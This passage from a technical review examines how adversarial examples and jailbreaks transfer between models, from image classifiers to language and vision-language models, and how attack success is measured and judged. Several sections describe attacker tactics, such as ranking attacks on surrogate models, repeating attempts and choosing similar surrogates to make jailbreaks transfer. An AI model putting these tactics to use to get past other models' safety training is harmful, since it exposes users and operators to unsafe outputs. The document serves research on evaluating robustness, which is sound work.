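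The CIFAR-10 experiment came close to that extreme. Write $q$ for the share of targets that an attack defeats, $\bar q$ for the average of these shares and $s$ for their standard deviation. The uncertainty about a single trial is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. Its average over the attacks is

$$\bar q(1-\bar q)-s^2 = 0.36\times 0.64-0.45^2\approx 0.028,$$

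about the same as for an attack with a 97% chance of success, or a 3% chance. If the published figures are right, at least 60% of the attacks defeated either fewer than 10 or more than 90 of the 100 targets. An attacker with the same architecture and data could have trained a few spare networks, tried the attacks on them and thrown away the ones that failed. The case is weaker for MNIST, where the standard deviation was 18 points out of a possible 27.

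The surrogate swap shows that an attack's success depends on the surrogate that produced it, but this does not make either image's outcome unpredictable. The swap fails as a test of prediction too, because each pair consists of two different altered images. Leaving out the shared failures also discards information that a cautious attacker would want, since knowing that an attack will fail is a reason not to launch it.

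The random forest results are better evidence for Katzir and Elovici's claim. An attacker who tests attacks on neural networks learns little about which ones will defeat a random forest, so this testing helps only if the attacker has some idea of what kind of model the target is.

They also used an attack that probably made transfer less likely, a version of HopSkipJump. It starts from a second image that the surrogate already assigns to the wrong class. It then searches along the line between the two images for the point where the surrogate's classification changes, treats the boundary there as flat, takes a small step, and repeats. The finished image lies only just past the surrogate's boundary. The images in the 2013 digit experiments did too, and enlarging their perturbations made them transfer far more often. An attacker who is allowed a larger perturbation would therefore have reason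 to move the image further past the boundary.

### Attackers who can afford to fail

Whether an uncertain attack is worth trying depends on the stakes. If success is worth $G$ to the attacker, failure costs $L$ and the chance of success is $p$, the attack pays on average when

$$pG>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

An attack with an 80% chance of success is worth attempting unless the harm from failure is more than four times the benefit of success. For the traveller at the airport, it may well be. Someone who posts banned images from throwaway accounts risks less and can keep trying. At an 8% chance per attempt, 28 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

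Katzir and Elovici mostly limit their claim to attackers who are sensitive to failure, but in their final sentence they drop this condition and say that transfer is not much of a threat to real-world systems. Their experiments do not support that broader claim.

### Ranking attacks before using them

An attacker who can choose among many attacks needs only a way to pick the better ones, even if none is certain to work. Elovici later worked on this problem with Levy, Amit and other colleagues. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022), they agree that an attacker with incomplete information cannot be certain of success. They suggest treating the target as a random draw from the models that fit what the attacker knows, and ranking each altered image by its chance of fooling a model drawn this way.

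To estimate that chance, they build the attack on one surrogate and try it on $m$ others. Counting successes on three models would give only four possible scores and leave many ties, so they use the probability $p_j$ that each model $j$ still gives to the correct label $y$:

$$S(x')=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-p_j(y\mid x')\big).$$

They tested this with three ranking models on four image collections. The surrogate, the ranking models and the target all had different architectures, with one exception for a type of transformer. They also removed images that were misclassified before any attack.

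Attacks built on DenseNet-121 with ImageNet photographs succeeded against Swin, a transformer, 20.2% of the time. When the attacks were ranked without using Swin, the top 5% succeeded 94.8% of the time and the top 20% succeeded 74.9% of the time. Across the 25 pairs of surrogate and target on ImageNet, success rates ranged from 19.6% to 60.2% without ranking, and from 93.4% to 100% for the top 5%. Predicting whether an individual attack will transfer therefore does not seem practically impossible, at least on ImageNet.

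Results on the other collections were more mixed. On CIFAR-10, ranking raised the success rate of one pair from 6.5% to 61.4%, but more than a third of the chosen attacks still failed. Ranking also cannot help much when hardly any attacks work. On a small set of road signs, only 1% of the attacks built on EfficientNet worked against a vision transformer, so even with a perfect ranking, only a fifth of the top 5% could succeed. The method reached that limit.

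The extra models appear to be essential. Levy and colleagues also tried ranking images with the surrogate alone, by its confidence in the clean image or by how much random noise reduced that confidence. These methods produced a useful ranking in only 45 of 100 combinations, and only for the top choice. Katzir and Elovici's pessimism is therefore reasonable for an attacker who has only one surrogate.

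What the attacker can choose also matters. Most of the gains above come from choosing among images, which suits someone who has a folder of malware and needs any one file to get through, but not the traveller at the airport, who has only one face. When Levy and colleagues fixed the image and ranked 27 perturbations of it, the method still helped, but less. This fits the earlier finding that success depends mostly on the original image.

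A 94.8% success rate also does not guarantee that a particular attack will succeed. About one in twenty of the chosen attacks failed, and an attacker could not have told from the ranking which ones would. The ranking models were trained on the same or similar data as the target. An attacker facing a company's private model can compute the same scores but cannot check whether that model resembles the ranking models.

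### Predicting from the similarity of two models

Other researchers predict how well attacks will transfer between two models by measuring how similar the models are. In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) give the same images to both networks and collect their feature vectors, the lists of numbers a network computes before choosing a label. They compress the surrogate's vectors to a few dimensions, project the target's vectors into the same space and measure how much the two sets of points overlap. Attacks tended to be more successful when the overlap was greater, with a correlation of 0.56. In a linear model, overlap accounts for about 31% of the variation in attack success.

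Dale and colleagues present this as a method for black-box targets because it does not need the target's weights or architecture. But it does need the target's feature vectors, which an online service that returns only labels would not supply. They used a handful of ImageNet networks and the fast gradient sign method. The method makes one prediction for each pair of surrogate and target models, so every attack built on that surrogate gets the same forecast for that target.

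Some signals help predict whether an attack on an individual image will transfer, but a useful one again depends on access to the second model. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the entropy of the second model's output on the altered image, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. Attacks that failed to transfer were concentrated where entropy was lowest, meaning the second model was very confident. Given one attack that transferred and one that did not, the one that transferred would have the higher entropy about 77% of the time. But an attacker who could see that output could usually see whether the attack had worked.

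Choosing a good surrogate without contacting the target is difficult too. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted direct attack and found no reliable link with how well attacks built on them transferred. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the study compared only ten groups of models, so even the larger values could be due to chance. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) reports that transfer attacks from a randomly picked surrogate can do far worse than a query-based attack. It proposes sending the target a few queries to select the surrogate, which gives up the advantage of having no contact with the target.

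### Splitting the average by what the attacker has matched

Researchers can report a separate average for each way the surrogate might differ from the target, rather than one overall average. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) does this with its DUMB framework, which compares the surrogate and target by dataset source, model architecture and class balance (whether the training set contains, say, as many cats as dogs). Each can match or differ, which gives eight cases.

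They trained 72 image classifiers on three two-way tasks: cats or dogs, men or women, and bicycles or motorbikes. For each task they collected one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google, used four class balances from 50/50 to 20/80, and trained three architectures. They ran seven attacks between every pair of models on the same task. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in each case, calculated from this design.

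| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 4.2% |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 12.5% |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 8.3% |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 25.0% |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 4.2% |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 12.5% |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 8.3% |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 25.0% |

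Two-thirds of the pairs have different architectures only because the study used three. With six, the share would have been five-sixths, and a plain average over all pairs would probably have been lower, even with the same attacks.

Architecture mattered most. The attacks worked much better between models with the same architecture, and Alecci and colleagues describe them as almost unsuccessful between models with different ones. In those cases, crude edits such as blurring the photograph or covering part of it with a black square more often beat the computed attacks. This result may not extend far beyond their two-class tasks and mostly older attacks. In the 2022 benchmark, for instance, the baseline attack usually transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture.

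Class balance affected the two classes in opposite ways. For example, when cats made up 20% of the training set, cat images were easier to attack than images from the larger class. An average over both classes hides this difference, and in security the rare class, such as malware or hate speech, is often the one that matters.

The evidence on dataset source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained models with attacks in the opposite direction. The datasets are mismatched in both directions, so a difference between the two does not show how much a mismatch reduces attack success.

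C1 also combines two situations that should be separate. Alecci and colleagues treat it as the white-box setting, and because they use one model for each combination, the surrogate and the target in C1 are the same network. But they say C1 also covers an attacker and a defender who independently use the same standard dataset and architecture. Those two would have different networks, as in Katzir and Elovici's experiments, where the average rates were 8% and 36%. Levy and colleagues found a similar gap between two ResNet-50 networks trained on the same data, with attacks succeeding 98% of the time on the surrogate and about 20% on the other. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which applies the framework to four of the eight cases, also labels matching data and architecture "white box".

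Splitting the average by case would help an attacker who knew which case applied. Alecci and colleagues point out that attackers usually do not know this unless they have the target itself. They noticed the problem when they tried to test large companies' online models and realised they had no idea what data to train a surrogate on.

### Estimating the risk to one defended model

A defender knows the target but not the surrogate. Levy and colleagues suggest that defenders measure success on only the $k$ attacks that an attacker would rank highest, because an attacker with few attempts will not choose at random. If $k$ were 5% of the attacks, this would raise the reported rate in the Swin example from 20.2% to 94.8%.

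Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, consider it infeasible to test every possible attack from every possible surrogate, so they propose testing a few surrogates that differ widely in their similarity to the target. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks respond to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. They recommend using more than two surrogates, with at least one scoring above roughly 0.55 and at least one below roughly 0.35.

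An auditor could check that a company had followed this procedure, and the procedure would probably expose more weaknesses than testing several near-identical surrogates. But it puts no upper limit on the success of attacks from other surrogates. Cox and Bunzel assume that attacks transfer better between more similar networks, but in the 2022 benchmark, the modified surrogates whose attacks transferred better were mostly less similar to the target. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the source of their typical scores, also found that attacks were more likely to succeed on larger or more complex targets. A similarity score cannot capture this effect because it is the same whichever of the two networks is the target.

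The suggested thresholds also leave a gap. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45, so an ordinary network picked by an attacker would probably fall between the two thresholds, where the procedure requires no test. Cox and Bunzel propose estimating risk from the test results by regression, but they do not specify the regression or report an experiment with it. A company that followed the procedure would know how its model fared against the surrogates it tried, but it would have no demonstrated way to use those results to estimate the risk from a new surrogate.

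## Transfer between language models, where success is a judgement

An image classifier labels an altered picture of a panda as either "panda" or something else, but a language model replies in free text, so someone has to read the reply to judge whether an attack worked. Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Jailbreaks can transfer between very different models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which one prompt drew unsafe replies from both a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and OPT-125m, which is about 560 times smaller.

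That paper's definition of transfer requires two models and a criterion for what counts as a jailbreak, such as a safety classifier or a human annotation. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

### One set of replies, four transfer rates

Suppose an attacker has 100 jailbreak prompts that all worked on a surrogate, and sends each of them to the target ten times.

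| Number of prompts | Refusals out of ten | Vague or useless replies | Usable harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A lenient judge counts every reply that is not a refusal as a success, so 160 of the 1,000 replies (16%) succeed. A strict judge counts only usable harmful replies, so 6% succeed. If a prompt succeeds when at least one of its ten replies does, the transfer rate is 50% under the lenient judge and 20% under the strict one.

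A prompt that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

so a 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten attempts. The formula holds for one prompt at a time and can mislead when $p$ is an average. Putting the strict judge's 6% into it would predict a rate of 46%, but the true figure is 20%, because 80 of the prompts never produced a usable reply.

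### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately.

One published comparison that fails the first condition reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack was scored on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak evaluation to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With 50 attempts per request and the model's randomness set high, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different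 judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition alone may account for much of an attack's apparent success.

Some of the 160 requests were also not very harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the original evaluation, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests on the first plain attempt.

The second condition concerns the judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, a judge that flags a share $t$ of the harmful replies and a share $u$ of the harmless ones will on average report

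$$t\alpha+u(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems for which half of the replies are actually harmful and a judge is right 80% of the time. The judge reports 46% harmful replies for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, the figures are 90% and 30%. Transfer rates are especially prone to this error because they involve at least two models. In an earlier study, for instance, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

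Real judges differ by much more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier trained for the task with three general chat models on the same replies. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. For the chat models, 81% to 94% of flagged replies were harmful, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. If 30 out of 100 replies were harmful, the classifier would report about 35 successes, and the chat model that caught the fewest would report about 2.

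*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against human labels, on replies from four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When harmful and harmless replies were equally common, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. This probably makes them look worse than they are in ordinary use. The study labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. By its printed counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper puts the harmful share at 78%, but it seems to have swapped the two percentages.)

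False alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, a model that never complies would appear to fail on 18% of prompts after ten attempts and 87% after a hundred. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) chose among six judges mainly by their rate of false alarms. About half of its 100 labelled examples were jailbreaks, leaving roughly 50 harmless replies for measuring that rate. Even a judge with no false alarms on 50 replies could have a true rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, ten attempts per prompt would produce at least one false success on about 45% of prompts.

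The language of the test can also affect the success rate. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study with human participants, the overall success rate was 27.8% in US English and 22.6% in Mexican Spanish. The rate for the image-and-text model Pixtral Large fell from 50.5% to 32.0%, while Claude's stayed at about 11%. The ranking of the models also changed, so no single correction factor could convert the English results into the Spanish ones.

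### What is left of the definition for images

Write $J(r)=1$ if the judge counts the reply $r$ as a jailbreak. For images, an untargeted attack transferred if $f_T(x')\neq y$. The counterpart for a language model is a probability,

$$q_T(x')=P\big[J(r)=1\big],\qquad r\sim T(x'),$$

where $r\sim T(x')$ means that the target draws its reply at random. The surrogate and the target keep their roles, and researchers can still fill in the table of joint outcomes once they have fixed a judge and a number of attempts. They can also keep the rule of counting only inputs that both models handled correctly before the attack, by leaving out requests that either model grants when someone asks plainly.

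The correct label $y$ has no counterpart for language models, since there are many acceptable ways to refuse. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ mostly disappears too, because a jailbreak may be far longer than the original request and need not resemble it. The limit that matters is therefore often the number of attempts.

An exact copy of the surrogate no longer guarantees a conditional transfer rate of 100%. In the invented example, 20 prompts each produced a usable harmful reply three times in ten. If one of these prompts succeeds on the surrogate, a single attempt on an identical copy will succeed 30% of the time. A transfer rate of 30% could therefore come from two identical models, and nobody can interpret it without knowing how often successful attacks work when repeated on the surrogate.

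Chouldechova and colleagues define the target as the trained network together with its settings, such as the operator's standing instructions and the degree of randomness. A company may also add filters that screen prompts and replies, and it can change any of these parts at any time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice.

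We can therefore learn little about such a service from tests on bare models. A 2026 survey of jailbreaks, whose title also begins with *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), tested prompts built using four models on three open-weight targets. The best attack had an average transfer rate of about 43%.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Many consist of a vision network, a language model and a small network that turns image features into vectors the language model can process. Adversarial images transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, so researchers had reason to expect image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models.

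Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that image jailbreaks mostly did not transfer. They tested more than 40 open models and built images on 30 of them, one model at a time, varying the vision network, the language model, its safety training, the starting image and the set of harmful requests. Each image worked on the model it was built on, for many different requests, but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision network or language model. An image built on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

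The researchers then looked for cases where transfer should be easier. They had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and helpful the replies were, and the attacked model scored about 87.5%. Three other models had started from the same parameters as the attacked model and trained on the same data plus some more. The image raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. It also had some effect on later versions of the attacked model, but this faded with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

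When Schaeffer and colleagues built images on eight models "highly similar" to the target, the score came close to the maximum for every target except one. That model was immune, and it differed only in that its connecting network was first trained separately. They had no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

They suggested two explanations. Training the connecting network separately in effect gives it a different starting point, so the way image information enters the language model may determine whether an attack transfers. Images may also give the attacker too much freedom. There are roughly $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used, compared with about $10^{104}$ strings of 20 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 160,000. An image can therefore work on eight particular models without exploiting anything they share with other models. They did not claim that transferable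 image jailbreaks do not exist, and they warned that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings.

Later work supports that warning. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised their images differently and report strong transfer from a single surrogate. They tested six open models from several families and three commercial ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Transfer therefore seems possible even between models that are not closely related.

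### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later developed a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, but that attacks on its activations, the numbers it computes internally, do not transfer unless the two models' activations line up.

Their proof concerns two networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes activations $\phi(x)$ and multiplies them by weights $w$:

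$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

The second network replaces the first network's activations $\phi(x)$ with $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights $w$ with $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so any altered input has exactly the same effect on both networks. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the activations shifts the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$.

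If $Q$ is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, the best attack on the first network pushes the second in the wrong direction half the time. The ratio of the second network's shift to the first's averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of activations. With $H=4{,}096$, the second network's shift is typically about 1.6% the size of the first's.

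The half of the proof about input attacks is almost trivial, because an input attack that succeeds on one network must also succeed on any network with identical outputs. This half does not explain why input attacks transfer between models that behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

Their experiments mostly agree with the proof. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in random seed. Attacks on the pixels worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, while attacks on inner layers transferred much less. They then attacked eight language models by inserting vectors, rather than words, directly into the network. These attacks rarely worked on other models of the same width, though they were also unreliable on the attacked models. They also tested 13 versions of one Llama model,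 the original and 12 saved at different points of further training. Many attacks worked as well on the other versions as on the one attacked.

Whether two models count as similar depends on the measure. Some pairs of independently developed language models scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment, the measure that Cox and Bunzel recommend for choosing test surrogates. That measure ignores rotations, though in the proof a rotation is enough to stop an attack on activations. Average cosine similarity, which does change under rotation, was above 0.9 for the versions of the Llama model and below 0.05 for the independent models.

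Gupta and colleagues explain the 2024 failures by treating an image as an attack on activations, because the connecting network passes the image to the language model as vectors. To support this explanation, they built text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models from the collection used in 2024. These jailbreaks transferred to some of the 14 other models, though the success of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100%. Attacks also transferred when they altered the vectors after the connecting network instead of the image.

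The evidence for the connecting network's role is good, but the proof does not establish that images count as activations. Images are inputs, so two vision-language models with identical outputs would share every image jailbreak. The experiments support a narrower claim, that these models' responses to unusual images are less alike than their responses to unusual text. The experiments also covered only models with a separate connecting network.

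### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether models with similar internal representations tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the surrogate model was the average score of its ten replies, and it succeeded on the target model if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

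To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how much two models agreed on which prompts were closest to each other in their internal representations. They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for the most similar pairs, but it was also good for some dissimilar pairs. High similarity may therefore be enough for shared jailbreaks, but it does not seem necessary. The link was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

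Models from one family share training data and safety training as well as representations, so the correlation between similarity and transfer could arise from any of these. Angell and colleagues therefore took three pairs of models from different families and made each pair more similar by training the surrogate on the target's replies to harmless requests. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the surrogate were more successful on the target after this training. Attacks built on the retrained surrogates also transferred better than attacks built on the originals.

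Angell and colleagues conclude that similarity causes transfer, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of similarity. Training on another model's replies also changes the surrogate's wording, style and knowledge, any of which might affect transfer. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but transfer rates did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. In the test with 10,329 fixed prompts, the target did not change either, so retraining the surrogate cannot have made any prompt more effective. It only made the surrogate better at picking out prompts that already worked.

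*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) does not study jailbreaks, but it gives another reason for caution. It tested whether internal states from one language model could steer another. Three pairs of models had detectably similar representations, but steering worked for only one pair. Mistral-7B showed no measurable effect from steering, although it had some of the best results when the study mapped states between models.

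### The same data, trained again

Katzir and Elovici studied how attacks fare when image classifiers differ only in their random starting weights. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on 150 language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 25 recipes for training data and, for each recipe, three models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. Every version replied 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and the researchers recorded how often it did not refuse.

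They compared these rates prompt by prompt, correcting for the noise that comes from having only 20 replies.

| What two models share | Correlation between their non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run therefore mattered far more than sharing a data recipe. Repeating a run with the same random seed on different hardware produced a model barely closer to the original than a run with a new seed did. However, two recipes can be different selections from the same source, so "different data" may still be fairly similar. The models also shared an architecture and had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

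The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on a second model in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety training changed, but in only 27% when the second model came from a new pretraining run. Yet the most effective tenth of the prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run with the same data. An attacker who tries many good prompts therefore loses little by finding them on a model from a different run, but a tester who reports only the most effective prompt may miss the one that works best on the next model.

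Shared pretraining also makes transfer easier to predict. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a pretrained model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a version fine-tuned for another task. The predictions were right about 75% of the time on a fine-tuned version not used to fit the predictor. How useful that is depends on how many of the jailbreaks transferred, since always guessing "yes" would be equally accurate if 75% of them did.

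Like the lenient judge in the invented example, Chang and colleagues counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal as a success, so their correlations describe shared failures to refuse rather than shared harm. To check their automated judge, they labelled 1,200 replies from four models themselves. On those replies, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's.

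## Explaining transfer by similar gradients and decision boundaries

If two models' losses rise in roughly the same direction from an image, a change that raises the surrogate's loss should also raise the target's. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over to another model. The formula assumes both losses are approximately linear around the image, an assumption that later work tries to relax.

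### How much of the effect carries over

Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the target's loss on the altered input, $J(\theta_T, x+\delta, y)$. An attack can therefore transfer to some degree without changing the target's answer. They study classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1, that compute a score $s(x)$ and answer with its sign. Their loss for attacks on inputs is $-y\,s(x)$, which is negative when the answer is right and positive when it is wrong. To make the target answer wrongly, an attack must raise its loss by more than $y\,s_T(x)$, the target's margin on the original input.

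Write $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's losses at the original input. The derivation has three steps.

1. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss is approximately linear:
$$J(\theta_T, x+\delta, y)\approx J(\theta_T, x, y)+\delta\cdot g_T .$$
2. The attacker makes the same approximation for the surrogate and maximises $\delta\cdot g_S$. If the budget limits the $L_2$ norm (the ordinary straight-line length), the best choice is to go straight along the surrogate's gradient, so $\delta=\epsilon\, g_S/\lVert g_S\rVert$.
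3. Putting this $\delta$ into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:
$$\text{gain}=\epsilon\,\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert}=\epsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert\,R,\qquad R=\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert\,\lVert g_T\rVert}.$$

$R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target has $R=1$ and a gain of $\epsilon\lVert g_T\rVert$, so $R$ is the transferred attack's gain as a fraction of the direct attack's gain. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

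Suppose the budget is 0.5, the target's gradient has norm 2 and the alignment is 0.3. The transferred attack gains 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, while a direct attack gains 1.0. If the target's margin is 0.4, the direct attack succeeds and the transferred one fails. To succeed with the same alignment, the transferred attack would need a budget above 0.67, assuming the approximation still holds over that distance.

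An alignment of 0.3 is far above chance. A random direction in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images typically has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{784}\approx 0.036$ with any given gradient. In the example, random noise of the same length would therefore change the target's loss by only about 0.036, and half the time it would lower the loss.

### Three measures

Demontis and colleagues derived two measures from the formula, the size of the target's gradient and the gradient alignment. They added a third, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They tested the measures on telling handwritten 8s from 9s and on detecting Android malware. For each task they trained several linear classifiers, a non-linear support vector machine and a small neural network, each with weak and with strong regularisation (a penalty during training that keeps a model simple). They trained surrogates and targets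 on separate data and repeated the digit experiments ten times.

For every kind of classifier, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. But this comparison used direct attacks, so it supports the formula's account of how vulnerable a target is, not its account of transfer. The pattern also holds only between classifiers of the same kind. A logistic classifier had the largest gradients on the digits but was not the most vulnerable. One reason is that multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes its gradients and margins ten times larger without changing its answers. Vulnerability depends on the margin divided by the gradient norm, which is roughly the distance to the decision boundary.

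For each pair of models, gradient alignment $R$ was averaged over the unaltered test images. In both tasks, this average had a statistically significant correlation with the target's error rate under transferred attacks divided by its error rate under direct attacks. Measuring alignment is quick because it does not require running an attack. However, the averages are for pairs of models, so they do not establish that alignment can predict which images' attacks will transfer.

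**Variability of the surrogate's loss.** This measure is not part of the formula. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at one input when the surrogate is trained on different samples of the same kind of data:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_S,x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_S,x,y)\big]^2 .$$

If $V$ is high, the peak that the attacker finds in the surrogate's loss may be due to the surrogate's particular training sample and have no equivalent in the target's loss. Strongly regularised surrogates had lower variability, and attacks built on them transferred better. The difference was significant for every kind of classifier in both tasks. On the digits, these surrogates did about as well when trained on a fifth of the data.

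The third measure worked less well for poisoning attacks, in which the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. The best surrogates were usually those regularised about as strongly as the target, and among support vector machines, higher variability even helped. In a face-recognition task, strong regularisation did not significantly affect how well the poisoning transferred.

### How many directions defeat both models?

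A single gradient direction could transfer by luck, so Tramèr and colleagues counted how many different directions defeat a model from the same starting image. They looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each stay within the budget $\epsilon$ and raise the loss by at least $\gamma$. Their method relies on the lemma that, for any gradient $g$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can each have alignment of at least $\alpha$ with $g$.

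To prove it, let $u_1,\dots,u_k$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 with that alignment. The part of $g$ that lies along $u_i$ has length $g\cdot u_i\ge\alpha\lVert g\rVert$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these parts cannot add up to more than the square of the whole:

$$k\,\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g\cdot u_i)^2\;\le\;\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

Dividing by $\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ gives $k\le 1/\alpha^2$. This limit, rounded down, is attainable if the input has at least that many dimensions. The sum of $k$ perpendicular unit vectors has an alignment of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them, so rotating the set until the sum points along $g$ gives each vector an alignment of at least $\alpha$ with $g$.

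The value of $\alpha$ depends on the budget. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ with alignment $\alpha$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert\alpha$. Setting this equal to $\gamma$ gives

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert},\qquad k=\left\lfloor\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}{\gamma}\right)^{2}\right\rfloor .$$

In the earlier example, $\alpha = 0.4/(0.5\times 2)=0.4$, so six perpendicular directions can each raise the loss by the required 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues print the reciprocal of this $\alpha$, which must be a slip, because it would exceed 1 whenever a direct attack raised the loss by more than required. The number of directions also falls with $\gamma$ and rises with $\epsilon$, the opposite of what they write.

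On MNIST, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that defeated a fully connected network, of which 24.87 also defeated a deeper one. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions defeated the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. On a malware task, they used a different method that changes at most ten features at a time, and found 42 separate perturbations on average, of which 22 transferred. Changing ten features at random caused no extra errors.

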